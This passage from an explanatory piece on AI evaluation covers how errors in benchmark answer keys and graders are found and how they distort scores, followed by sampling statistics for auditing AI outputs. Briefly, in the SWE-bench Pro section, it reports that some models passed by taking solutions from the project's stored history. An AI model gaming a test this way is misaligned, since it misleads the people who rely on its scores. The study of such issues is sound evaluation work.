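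Only 27% of the questions passed unchanged, but the rest did not necessarily have wrong answers. Repairs also covered ambiguous wording, missing conditions and faulty notation, and some of the 689 may be sound. Eight models gained 7 to 10 percentage points on average from the revision, and 30 to 40 points on questions whose original wording or answer was wrong. If those questions account for nearly all of the gain, a rough guess is that they make up a quarter of the benchmark.

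Second opinions can also be wrong. The two human relabellings of ImageNet agree for only 86% of images on whether the original label is right, and they put the error rate at 11.1% and 15.7%. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports more invalid questions in two benchmarks that the team behind the SVAMP example had already revised. Many of the faulty answer keys were calculated as if constant percentage growth added the same amount each year.

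### Reading errors from the pattern of answers

Because expert time is expensive, researchers use answers that models have already given to look for errors in the answer key. Item response theory, which psychologists use to analyse human exams, describes how the chance of answering a question correctly depends on the test-taker's ability. On a sound question, the chance rises with ability. If weak models match the key and strong ones don't, the key may be wrong.

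Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, applied this idea to 114 models and about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from seven benchmarks. They write the probability that model $m$ matches the key on question $i$ as

$$P(y_{im}=1) = c_i + (d_i - c_i)\,\sigma\big(a_i(\theta_m - b_i)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's ability, $b_i$ is the question's difficulty, and $a_i$ is how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. The floor $c_i$ is the probability that a very weak model answers correctly, often about one in four when there are four options. The ceiling $d_i$ is the probability that an arbitrarily strong model answers correctly, which should be close to 1. The method has four steps.

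1. Estimate every model's ability from the questions on which better models clearly did better, and keep those abilities fixed.
2. For each question, fit the curve twice: once with the ceiling forced to 1, so that it can only rise with ability, and once with the ceiling forced to 0, so that it can only fall.
3. Calculate how well each curve accounts for the models' answers, using the average log-likelihood $\ell$, and subtract: $\Delta\ell_i = \ell_i(d_i=0) - \ell_i(d_i=1)$.
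4. Rank the questions by $\Delta\ell_i$ and start checking at the top.

In an invented example, 30 models answer one question, and six of the ten weak models, three of the ten middling ones and none of the ten strong ones match the key. The best-fitting curve that can't fall as models get stronger is a flat line at 30%, with an average log-likelihood of −0.61. A curve that can fall may pass through 60%, 30% and 0%, which gives −0.43. The difference of +0.18 puts the question near the top of the list. One of the real errors that Land and Bikel print scores 0.158. The answer preferred in its key is about business etiquette and claims that women in Japan are expected to take the lead in meetings.

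The pattern looks the same whether the answer key is wrong or the question leads strong models into the same mistake. It also provides no information when all the models give the same answer. Land and Bikel removed 1,685 such questions before fitting the curves, and separately analysed the smaller number that every model had missed.

When several models all give the same answer and it differs from the key, the key may be wrong. Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, ran twelve models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 MMLU questions and examined those where all twelve gave the same answer and it differed from the key. There were 69, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026). The key was wrong in 63 cases, and the other 6 remained unresolved. The models' shared answer was right in 61 cases.

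### Agents that read the task

Both of these methods compare models' answers with the key, so they flag suspicious questions but don't show what is wrong with them. Wang and colleagues built Auto Benchmark Audit, in which an AI agent (a model that can open files and run commands) examines each task's instructions, software environment, and tests or reference answer. For every fault it reports, the agent must cite the file where it found the evidence. In one example, the model being tested is supposed to look through a project's history with a program called git, but git isn't installed.

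The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of the 34,285 tasks across 168 benchmarks, and only minor ones in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2%) and most common in medicine (41.5%) and safety (42.2%), where scoring is often more complicated.

Wang and colleagues also gave the agent recordings of earlier attempts at the tasks in eight benchmarks. This raised the share of tasks it marked as having major faults by an average of 8.5 percentage points. On average, only 53% of the tasks marked as major with the recordings had received the same mark when the agent read the files alone. The result for an individual task therefore depends a good deal on what the auditor is given.

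### How much a flag is worth

A method for finding errors can flag sound questions or miss faulty ones. The table gives the available evidence on both failures and includes one more method, from *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (Berriche, Shalby and colleagues, 2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks.

| What raises the flag | Flags that held up | Who decided | Errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
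| Strong models reject the key, weak ones match it (Land and Bikel) | 95% of the top 200 | An AI model | Slightly over half |
| An agent reads the task (Wang and colleagues) | 73% of 56, or 91% counting partial matches | Human reviewers | 14 of 21 |
| All twelve models reject the key (Yue and Vance) | 63 of 69 | The researchers | 34 of 85 |
| Most models reject the key (Berriche and colleagues) | 238 of 998 | An AI verifier with web search | Unknown |

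The 95% figure looks best but has the weakest support. Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 combine the judgements of several strong models and treated the result as the correct verdict. The flags also come from strong models disagreeing with the answer key, so the 95% may partly reflect strong models agreeing with one another. A simple count of how many of the ten best models rejected the key gave 91.5% on the same test.

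The evidence for the agent's recall, the share of real errors it finds, is more independent. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks for models, had proposed repairs without seeing the agent's findings. Wang and colleagues counted 21 faults that these repairs addressed, and the agent had found 14 of them, or 17 counting partial matches.

Yue and Vance's method is precise, but it failed to flag 51 of 85 errors that were already known. This is unsurprising, because one model that matches the key is enough to prevent a flag. A looser rule finds more errors but raises more false alarms. *From Small to Large* (2026), an audit of medical exam questions, found 94 questions on which none of twelve models matched the key and at least eight agreed on the same other answer. An AI auditor and a second AI reviewer both faulted the key on 59 of these, or 63%.

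Models also make the same mistakes. In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), when two models both answered a question about pictures incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 64–74% of the time. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models agreed on an answer that differed from the answer key on six science questions, and the models were wrong on four of them.

Berriche and colleagues flagged 1,140 questions on which most models disagreed with the answer key. An automated verifier with access to web search checked 998 of them, confirming 238 errors (23.8%), rejecting 653 flags and leaving 107 undecided. The 23.8% applies only to questions that already looked wrong, not to the benchmarks as a whole. The confirmed errors make up 0.5% of the 48,662 questions in the eight benchmarks, but that isn't the overall error rate either, since nobody checked the unflagged questions.

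If $\phi$ is the share of questions flagged, $p$ the share of flagged questions that are faulty and $q$ the share of unflagged ones that are faulty, the error rate of the benchmark is

$$r = \phi p + (1-\phi)q$$

The 23.8% is an estimate of $p$, as Berriche and colleagues say. Land and Bikel estimate all three quantities, at least by the AI model's verdicts. They flagged 874 of 19,164 questions (4.6%), and 81% of these were mislabelled or had no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the rest. That gives an error rate of 0.046 × 0.81 + 0.954 × 0.03, or about 6.6%. A little under half of the faulty questions were not flagged, because the unflagged group is so much larger.

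The way data is stored can also produce false flags. *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026) searched Taiwanese exams for repeated questions whose official answers differed from year to year, and found 27 apparent conflicts, only 2 of which were real. In 14 cases the questions referred to different pictures, which were missing from the extracted text, and in 9 the answers differed only in spacing or punctuation.

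### Software tests as answer keys

Programming benchmarks usually have no written answers. To make SWE-bench, researchers collected bug reports from public software projects and the tests the projects' developers used when they fixed the bugs. A model receives the report and the code, writes a fix, and passes if the hidden tests succeed. The tests serve as the answer key, but the developers wrote them to check one particular change.

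OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after software developers had screened its 500 problems for faults. In February 2026 it published an audit and stopped using the benchmark to measure coding ability. The auditors examined 138 problems that models often failed to solve, and at least 59.4% of these had tests that reject correct solutions, according to Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). The 59.4% applies only to these suspicious problems and amounts to about 82 of them, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training.

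Tests can also be too weak, which lets a model pass with a repair that doesn't work. Yu and colleagues (2025), cited by Wang and colleagues, found insufficient tests in 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems.

SWE-bench Pro, the intended successor, has similar faults. *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, an article in The Decoder, describes OpenAI's audit of the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automated screen first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final decision, finding 200 tasks flawed (27.4% of the 731). Five experienced developers separately reviewed the same cases and judged 249 flawed (34.1%).

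Some tests were too strict. In one task, the instructions asked for a single space but the hidden test required two, so a model that followed the instructions would fail. Others depended on requirements that appeared only in the hidden tests. Some were too shallow and passed incomplete repairs, and some task descriptions misled the model.

The two reviews agreed on 74% of cases, but they would have agreed on about 65% by chance, because both called most of the 286 tasks flawed. Cohen's kappa is roughly 0.26, lower than for the insurer's two handlers. From the totals, the developers must have rejected about 62 tasks that the agents and the researcher accepted, while the reverse happened in only about 12. Whether a test is unfair seems to be partly a matter of judgement, for instance about how much a competent programmer should be able to guess. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the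 automated screen had passed.

Models can pass some flawed tasks. In eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3%, and the higher score means passing about 587 tasks. Only 482 tasks were not on the developers' list of flawed ones, including 445 that they never reviewed. Even if the best model passed all 482, it must also have passed at least 105 that the developers considered flawed. The tests for those tasks may have been weak, or the model may have guessed the unstated requirements. It may also have copied solutions. Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models took the solution from the project's stored history.

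An automatic scorer can mark an answer incorrectly even when the answer key is right. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts rejected answers into three categories: model error, where the model is wrong; benchmark error, where the question or reference answer is defective; and grader error, where the scorer fails to recognise a correct answer. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, found a grader error in a set of 96 tax questions. The scorer deleted decimal points before reading a number, so it read a correct answer of $259,487.13 as nearly 26 million dollars. Correcting this fault and another that prevented the scorer from crediting answers of zero raised three models' scores by more than 80 percentage points each.

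Xiao and Cai also describe a workplace task in which a model must tell managers the total cost of some equipment and whether their budgets cover it. The test checks only the totals, so a reply with the right totals receives full marks even if it gets every budget decision wrong.

### When wrong keys change the ranking

Suppose a share $r$ of the keys is wrong, and let $A$ be a model's true accuracy over all the questions. On the wrongly keyed questions, the model gives the right answer a share $b$ of the time and the key's wrong answer a share $m$ of the time. It loses credit for the first group and gains credit for the second, so

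$$A_{\text{observed}} = A - r(b - m)$$

(The formula assumes that each question has a right answer. For questions that have none, accuracy isn't defined.)

If 6.5% of the answers in a benchmark's key are wrong, a perfect model scores 93.5%. A model that is right on 95% of questions, and matches the key on 1% of those where the key is wrong, scores about 89%. Strong models seldom match a wrong key by chance, so they lose almost the key's full error rate, $r$, which limits how high any model can score.

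When $b - m$ is similar for all the models, every score falls by about the same amount and the ranking stays the same. This is roughly what happened in *From Small to Large*, where removing 125 questions with faulty keys raised the accuracy of all twelve models by two to three points. Their order didn't change, except that two models that had been tied ended up 0.3 points apart.

Two models swap ranks if the difference between their values of $b - m$, multiplied by $r$, exceeds the real gap. With 10% of keys wrong and a real gap of 2 points, that difference has to be more than 0.2. Independent mistakes rarely produce such a difference, but familiarity with the key can. Land and Bikel found one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) that agreed with wrong keys 78% of the time, compared with 38% for similar models. If every question had two options and 5% of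 the keys were wrong, the measured gap between this model and the similar ones would be off by 4 points in its favor. The model may have trained on data that overlapped with the benchmark, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark, but the answers alone can't show which.

Errors in one kind of question can also lower some models' scores more than others'. In a set of tax calculations, the reference program ignored an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction came out negative. Xiao and Cai's correction changed 27 of 300 reference answers and narrowed the gap between two models.

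The number of wrong labels in a benchmark is a poor guide to how much they distort scores. In ImageNet-Hard, 32% of the images that come from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers. Yet when Guo rescored the models against the classes that people had found in each picture, the best model's accuracy changed by only 1 point, and none of the top ten moved more than two places. Presumably the models struggle with these pictures under any label, so $b is hardly larger than $m$. For the medical calculations in MedCalc-Bench, by contrast, Ye and colleagues scored leading models against recomputed labels and found that the original keys had lowered the models' scores by 16 to 23 points. Those models could do the calculations, and they rarely got the same wrong numbers as the key.

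Faults in scoring programs can change rankings more than wrong labels do. Berriche and colleagues standardised how they prompted, ran and scored the models without changing the questions or answers. Nine out of ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. One benchmark's scoring program cut off each response at the first line break, which lowered one model's score by 85.9 points because its answers came later.

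### When AI systems help to repair the key

In most of these audits, an AI system chose which questions people would recheck, and sometimes it also proposed the new answer. If reviewers accept the models' answers too readily, the answer key will shift towards those answers, and scores will rise partly because wrong answers are marked correct.

The choice of which questions to review can cause this even when the reviewers make no mistakes. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 60 of 1,000 questions, and a model answers 50 of those correctly but repeats the key's mistake on the other 10. An audit that checks only the questions where the model disagrees with the key corrects the 50 and misses the 10. The model's score was 4 points too low before the corrections and is 1 point too high afterwards, because the 10 remaining errors all count in its favour.

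Suggestions can also sway the reviewers who see them, as they did the radiologists. The best evidence that suggested repairs can hold up when reviewers can't see them comes from MedCalc-Bench. Ye and colleagues had an AI model recompute each score five times without seeing the original label, and kept an answer if at least four runs agreed. They then picked 50 cases from those where the old and new labels differed most. Physicians worked out most of these from the patient's notes, with both labels hidden. The new labels matched the physicians' answers 74% of the time and the old ones 20%. The new labels were a clear improvement, but 26% still disagreed with the physicians, so it would have been a mistake to adopt them all without review.

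Other safeguards are less convincing. *From Small to Large* used a second reviewer that was instructed to defend the published key, and it still rejected the key in 125 of the 136 flagged cases. But the first auditor and the second reviewer were both AI models and may have made the same mistakes. Human experts made the final decisions for HLE-Verified, though they had access to the models' answers. The HLE-Verified team works at Alibaba, which develops language models and so has some interest in how models score.

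Some disputes may have no clear answer. In *Theoria* (2026), an AI system for checking reasoning disagreed with HLE's key on nine problems that it had certified as solved. Four AI judges favoured the system's answer on two and the key on one, but could not settle the other six. Choosing a new answer in such cases replaces one doubtful label with another, which is a good reason to keep an "uncertain" category, as Zhai and colleagues did.

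Reviewers can check for errors like the 10 hidden ones in the example with fairly little extra work. Besides the disputed questions, they can review a random sample of those on which the models and the key agree, without knowing which are which. *From Small to Large* included 60 such questions among the 612 that its auditor judged. A sample of 60 is enough to reveal a serious problem but not to measure a small one. If 1% of the undisputed answers in the key were wrong, a sample of that size would contain no errors more than half the time.

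## How many outputs must be checked, and which ones?

Leave the handlers' own mistakes aside for a moment, and suppose the insurer only wants to know what share of the 10,000 summaries they would accept. They have read 400 and accepted 372. The other 9,600 could in principle be much better or much worse. The insurer can say something about them only because a computer drew the 400 at random, which gave every summary the same 1-in-25 chance of selection, whatever its length or subject. The number of bad summaries in the sample therefore depends only on how many there are in the batch and on luck, and anyone can calculate the effect of luck. (The calculation doesn't work for a sample chosen in another way, such as the summaries that customers complained about.)

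If the handlers would accept only 88% of the whole batch, for example, a typical sample of 400 would contain about 352 acceptable summaries, and fewer than one sample in 500 would contain 372 or more. A true figure of 88% is therefore hard to believe. If the true figure were 92%, a typical sample would contain about 368, and 372 would not be surprising.

A confidence interval collects the values that pass this kind of test. The version named after the statistician Edwin Wilson keeps every possible share $\theta$ for which

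$$|\hat{p} - \theta| \le z\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)}{n}}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share that the handlers accepted in the sample and $n$ is the number of summaries they read. The square root is the standard error, which measures how far a sample's share typically falls from the batch's. The multiplier $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, because about 95% of random samples fall within 1.96 standard errors of the truth. Solving for $\theta$ gives the two ends of the interval:

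$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With 372 out of 400, the interval runs from about 90.1% to 95.1%. It extends further below 93% than above it because samples vary more when the true share is closer to one half. The "95%" means that if the insurer repeated the audit many times with fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true share.

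The formula does not include the size of the batch. Each randomly drawn summary gives about as much information about the mix of good and bad summaries in a batch of 10,000 as in a batch of 10 million. Drawing without replacement adds a small correction, which multiplies the standard error by $\sqrt{1 - n/N}$, where $N$ is the size of the batch. The correction makes a large difference only when the sample is a large part of the batch. With 400 checks, the insurer's interval would be about 5.0 points wide for a batch of 10 million, 4.9 for its batch of 10,000, and 2.3 for a batch of 500.

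The number of checks matters much more. The standard error shrinks with the square root of $n$, so halving it takes four times as many checks. To get within about one percentage point either way, the insurer would need roughly 2,500 checks from a very large batch, or 2,000 from this one.

Checking more summaries does not correct the handlers' mistakes. If they accept 93% of the summaries when only 90% are correct, a larger sample will only narrow the insurer's interval around the wrong number.

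### When the audit finds no errors

Suppose the handlers had accepted all 400 summaries. The observed error rate would be zero, but the rest of the batch might still contain bad ones. If a share $e$ of the summaries is bad, the probability that a random sample of 400 contains none of them is $(1-e)^{400}$. This falls to 5% when $e$ is about 0.75%, so if the error rate were higher than that, the sample would probably have included at least one bad summary.

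The same calculation for any number of checks gives the rule of three: after $n$ checks without an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate is about $3/n$. (The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0.)

Under this rule, showing that a system errs less than once in 10,000 outputs takes about 30,000 checks without a single error. That is three times the insurer's whole batch, so a claim of this kind has to be about the system's output in general. Even within the batch, if exactly one summary were bad, the handlers would have to read 9,500 of the 10,000 to have a 95% chance of finding it.

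Checks will often fail to show that a system meets the standard, even when it does. A system that errs once in 20,000 outputs, half the permitted rate, has only about a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 checks without an error. If the handlers find one error, they need about 47,000 checks in total to support the same claim.

At these rates, the handlers' mistakes would also outnumber the system's. If handlers miss four errors in ten, 400 accepted summaries in a row would show only that the error rate is below about 1.25%, not 0.75%. Handlers also reject about one correct summary in 90, which would produce over 300 false alarms in 30,000 checks. Someone would have to recheck each one before concluding anything.

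### Dividing the batch before sampling

So far the insurer has ignored the confidence marks. Suppose 97% of the 9,000 high-confidence summaries are acceptable but only 60% of the 1,000 low-confidence ones are, so that 93.3% are acceptable overall. A simple random sample of 400 will contain about 40 low-confidence summaries, but it could easily contain 30 or 50, and the more it contains, the lower the estimate will tend to be.

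Stratified sampling removes this source of luck. The insurer decides in advance how many summaries to draw from each group, draws them at random within the group, and weights the results by the size of the groups. If $w_j$ is group $j$'s share of the batch and $\hat{\theta}_j$ is the share accepted among the $n_j$ summaries checked from it, then

$$\hat{\theta} = \sum_j w_j \hat{\theta}_j \qquad\qquad \text{standard error} \approx \sqrt{\sum_j w_j^2\, \frac{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}{n_j}}$$

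The weights are essential. If the handlers read 200 summaries from each group and calculated the overall acceptance rate without weights, they would get about 78.5%, because low-confidence summaries would make up half the sample but only a tenth of the batch.

The insurer can divide 400 checks between the groups in several ways:

| Method | High-confidence checks | Low-confidence checks | Standard error (points) |
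|---|---|---|---|
| Simple random sample | about 360 | about 40 | 1.25 |
| Equal numbers | 200 | 200 | 1.14 |
| Proportional to group size | 360 | 40 | 1.12 |
| Neyman allocation | 303 | 97 | 1.01 |

Neyman allocation gives the smallest standard error. It sets $n_j$ in proportion to $w_j\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$, the size of the group multiplied by how much its summaries vary in correctness. Almost all the high-confidence summaries are acceptable, so the insurer would probably learn little from checking another one. It learns more from each check of a low-confidence summary, because those are harder to predict. With this allocation, about 262 checks would give as precise an estimate as a simple random sample of 400.

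Checking only the low-confidence summaries is a good way to find errors to fix, since 40 in every 100 are bad, compared with 3 in every 100 of the others. But it can't be used to estimate the overall error rate, because it leaves the high-confidence summaries unchecked. That group is nine times as large, so it contains 270 of the 670 bad summaries despite its lower error rate.

The method doesn't require anyone to trust the confidence marks. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* that confidence is used only to divide the outputs into groups. The random sampling and the weights make the estimate valid. If the marks meant nothing, both groups would have the same accuracy, and the insurer would gain no precision but, under proportional allocation, would lose none either. This matters because language models are poor judges of their own accuracy.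 Choi and colleagues tested eight models on 1,000 questions with pictures. All eight were overconfident, and one model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 59.6 points.

To see how much the allocation matters in practice, Choi and colleagues simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU. They knew from the answer key that the model's accuracy was 80.54%, but each simulated audit used the key only for the questions selected for checking. They grouped the answers into bands by stated confidence, merged any band with fewer than 25 answers into a neighbour, and repeated each audit 5,000 times.

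With 200 labels, the typical error (the root-mean-square distance from 80.54%) was 4.56 percentage points when every band got the same number of checks, 2.46 points with proportional allocation and 2.41 with Neyman allocation. By the usual formula, a simple random sample of 200 would have had an error of about 2.8 points. Equal allocation was therefore less accurate than ignoring the confidence scores altogether, although it had barely increased the insurer's error.

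The difference comes from the number and size of the groups. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were high-confidence, so one band held most of them and the others were sparse. Equal allocation put most of the checks in the sparse bands and left few for the band that largely determined the overall accuracy. The insurer has only two groups, so even an equal split gives the large one half the checks.

The Neyman result in this simulation is slightly unrealistic because it uses each group's true accuracy, which an auditor doesn't know in advance. Choi and colleagues suggest estimating these accuracies from a small pilot, in three steps.

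1. Check about 10 outputs at random from each group.
2. If $x$ of the $m$ outputs in a group's pilot are correct, estimate its accuracy as $(x + \tfrac{1}{2})/(m+1)$.
3. Divide the remaining checks in proportion to the number of unread outputs in each group multiplied by $\sqrt{\theta_j(1-\theta_j)}$, using those estimates.

The added half keeps the insurer from abandoning checks on a group because of a perfect pilot result. Suppose the pilot finds 10 of 10 summaries acceptable at high confidence and 6 of 10 at low confidence. Without the adjustment, the insurer would estimate that high-confidence summaries don't vary and would never check another one. With it, the estimated share of acceptable high-confidence summaries is 95%, and about 302 of the remaining 380 checks go to that group. Including the pilot, the final split is 312 high-confidence and 88 low-confidence checks, which is close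 to the ideal split.

If the insurer pools the pilot with the later checks and takes a simple average, the estimate for a group with high accuracy will be too high on average over many audits. The rule assigns fewer further checks to such a group when its pilot happens to look very good than when it looks bad, so lucky pilots get more weight in the average than unlucky ones. Choi and colleagues avoid this by counting the pilot outputs as known and using only the later sample to estimate the share correct among the rest.

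They also use Hoeffding's inequality to give a guarantee that holds whatever the accuracy in each group. With proportional allocation of $n$ checks, the probability of an error of $\epsilon$ or more is at most $2e^{-2\epsilon^2 n}$. For the insurer's 400 checks, the estimate is therefore within 6.8 points of the true value with at least 95% probability, which is far less precise than the Wilson interval. The observed failure rates in the simulation stayed below these limits. But the exercise assumed that the labels were right, and an auditor checking insurance claims has no answer key to compare with.

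### Giving some outputs a better chance of selection

Two groups are a crude way to use what the insurer knows. A mistake in a claim for 90,000 costs more than one in a claim for 200, so the insurer may want a different chance of selection for every summary. It can do this and still estimate the accuracy of the whole batch, provided that it corrects for the unequal chances. If $p_i$ is the probability that summary $i$ enters the sample $A$, and $c_i$ is 1 if the handlers accept it and 0 if they don't, the estimate is

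$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i \in A} \frac{c_i}{p_i}$$

Inverse-probability weighting counts a sampled summary that had a 1-in-2 chance of selection as two summaries, and one that had a 1-in-100 chance as a hundred. Over many audits, the larger weights offset how rarely the less likely summaries are sampled, so the estimate is right on average.

The insurer must record the selection probabilities, and it must set them before it sees the verdicts. Every probability must be above zero, because no weight can make up for summaries that are never selected. If a probability is very small, a single summary can change the estimate a lot. For example, if small claims have a 1-in-500 chance of selection, one bad summary found among them counts as 500 and adds 5 percentage points to the estimated error rate for the batch of 10,000.

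In active testing, the auditors also use what they have found so far to decide what to check next. Kossen and colleagues (2021), whom Choi and colleagues cite, developed a version for evaluating machine learning models. The auditors look where they expect errors, and the weights prevent this from distorting the estimate.

In *Not All Mislabels Are Equal*, Lin, Krever and colleagues (2026) use this approach to audit labels in wildlife data. Companies buy "biodiversity credits" that pay landowners for healthier ecosystems, and the payment can depend on which species are identified in sensor records. Software labels many of these records, sometimes wrongly. In data from Kenya, the diversity score fell from 8.16 to 4.94 after experts checked the submitted labels. Mistaking cattle for a lion adds a rare species that was never there, whereas confusing two common antelopes might hardly change the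 payment. Lin and colleagues therefore direct the experts towards large groups of records whose corrections could change the score most.

Their method works as follows for the insurer. Before each check, the handlers predict the accuracy of every group from the results so far and combine these predictions into one for the whole batch, $\hat{\theta}$. They draw a group $g$ with a chosen probability $r_g$, then draw one unread summary at random from that group. Once they have a verdict $c$, they correct the prediction:

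$$X = \hat{\theta} + \frac{M_g}{N r_g}\,(c - a_g)$$

Here $M_g$ is the number of unread summaries in group $g$ and $a_g$ is the group's predicted accuracy. Suppose that at the start of the audit the predictions are 97% for the high-confidence group and 60% for the low-confidence group, or 93.3% for the batch, and the handlers have a 24% chance of drawing from the low-confidence group. They draw a summary from that group, and it is bad. The correction is 1,000/(10,000 × 0.24) × (0 − 0.60), or −25 points, which lowers the estimated accuracy of the batch to 68.3%.

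One such estimate is very rough, but the average over all the summaries the handlers might have drawn exactly equals the true accuracy, even when the predictions are wrong. If the accuracy at low confidence were 40%, both the average estimate and the batch's true accuracy would be 91.3%. Poor predictions make the estimates vary more without biasing them, so the handlers need more checks. To guard against very small probabilities, Lin and colleagues also reserve part of the sampling for groups in proportion to their number of unread records.

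### Stopping when the result looks good

An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid when the auditor decides on the number of checks in advance, say 400, and calculates one interval at the end. An auditor who chooses each check based on earlier ones will want to stop once the answer seems clear, but the 95% no longer holds if they do.

Suppose instead that the insurer calculates an interval after 100, 200, 300 and 400 checks. Each interval has roughly a 5% chance of missing the true value, but the chance that at least one of the four misses is about 13%. With ten equally spaced calculations, it is about 19%. If the insurer kept checking summaries and recalculating the interval forever, an interval would certainly miss eventually. An insurer that stops as soon as it likes the result may well stop when the interval misses the true value.

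Stopping early also distorts the estimate. If the true accuracy is 93%, there is a 23% chance that the first 20 summaries are all acceptable. An auditor who stops there and reports 100%, but otherwise continues to 400, will report too high a figure on average, even if they judge every summary honestly.

One remedy is to set the number of checks in advance, but that wastes effort if the answer becomes clear early. A confidence sequence lets the auditor stop at any time. It is a series of intervals, one after each check, with at least a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value, so the guarantee holds whenever the auditor stops.

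Lin and colleagues construct theirs from a kind of betting game. For each possible accuracy $m$, imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true accuracy is higher than $m$. After check $i$, the gambler's money is multiplied by

$$1 + \lambda_i(X_i - m)$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a stake chosen before the check and $X_i$ is the estimate from that check. If $m$ is the true accuracy, the bets are fair and the gambler can't expect to gain. A result called Ville's inequality then says that the chance of *ever* turning 1 unit into 40 is at most 1 in 40, however long the game continues. So if the gambler does reach 40, the auditor can discard $m$. A second gambler bets in the other direction, also with a limit of 40. The chance that either one wrongly eliminates the true accuracy is at most 2 in 40, or 5%.

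For example, suppose $m$ = 80% and the stake is 0.5, with simple random draws from a very large batch, so $X_i$ is 1 for an acceptable summary and 0 for a bad one. Each acceptable summary multiplies the money by 1.1 and each bad one by 0.6. If the true accuracy were 80%, the average factor would be 0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 1, so the game would be fair. If the handlers accept 66 of the first 71 summaries, the gambler has about 42 units, and the auditor can permanently rule out 80%. Repeating this for every value of $m$ leaves an interval that can only get narrower.

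This protection usually costs extra checks. Lin and colleagues compared methods on 33,403 labels from Kenya, all of which experts had already verified. The aim was to estimate the share of wrong labels to within 2 percentage points at 95.5% confidence. An earlier confidence sequence needed a median of 4,021 checks. A fixed-sample method that makes no assumptions about the error rate needed 4,154, but an ordinary approximate interval needed only 1,481. (The approximate method had an unfair advantage, because the researchers gave it the true variance of the errors.)

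Their own method needed a median of 603 checks over 100 simulated audits, even though it gives the stricter guarantee. The saving is possible because the wrong labels in Kenya were strongly clustered by camera station, so results from a station helped predict what else the experts would find there. Part of the saving came from how the method chose which records to check. On all four datasets compared, the same confidence sequence needed fewer checks with this choice than with random sampling.

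The advantage depends on the data, though. On two of the four datasets, the ordinary approximate interval needed fewer checks than the new method. On a set of names in news text, a competing confidence sequence also had a lower median number of checks, but it reached the required precision within the budget in only three-quarters of the audits. An insurer whose errors follow no pattern shouldn't expect 603 checks to be enough.

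### Asking the same question again

All of this applies to a fixed set of outputs, the insurer's 10,000 existing summaries, each of which is either right or wrong. But a language model usually has some randomness in how it writes, so the same claim file might produce a good summary one time and a bad one the next. To know how the system will perform on future claims, the insurer has to consider both that some files are harder than others and that the system may handle the same file differently each time.

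Let $p_i$ now be the probability that the system summarises file $i$ correctly on any one attempt. Suppose the insurer draws $n$ files at random and has each summarised $k$ times. The standard error of the estimated accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_W^2}{nk}}$$

where $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance of $p_i$ between files and $\sigma_W^2$ is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$, the variance between attempts at the same file. Extra attempts reduce only the second term.

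Two imaginary systems are both 93% accurate. System A always succeeds on 93% of files and always fails on the rest, while system B has a 93% chance of success on every file. If the handlers check four summaries of each of 100 files, the standard error is 2.55 points for system A and 1.28 for system B. For A, the three extra summaries of each file add no information, so an insurer that treated the 400 summaries as separate cases would report an interval half as wide as it should be. With one summary of each of 400 files, the standard error is 1.28 points for either system. Checking new files is therefore a better way to estimate average accuracy than checking more summaries of the same files.

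But auditors can tell the two systems apart only by running the same files more than once, and the difference matters to users. With system A, staff could learn which files to handle themselves. With system B, they could never be sure of any summary, but a second attempt would usually fix a bad one.

Benchmark scores usually don't show this difference. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google DeepMind benchmark that measures it. The exam has 544 easy prompts in 136 families of four closely related prompts. One prompt shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word. The aim is to find out whether models can solve such tasks, and slight variations of them, every time, according to Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*.

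Kelly and colleagues tested 18 models on families of four prompts. The five best models answered 96–98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. When one success in four attempts was enough, they got full marks on every family. But when a model had to answer all four prompts correctly on every repeat, the same five passed only 85.8% of families on average, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

These results suggest that the models fall between system A and system B. A model gives sixteen answers per family, four to each of four prompts. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, a model would get all sixteen right in about 61% of families. The models did much better than that, so their mistakes must be concentrated in certain families, as with system A. But they could answer the prompts they missed correctly on another attempt, as with system B. Visual perception accounted for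 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text and symbolic tasks.

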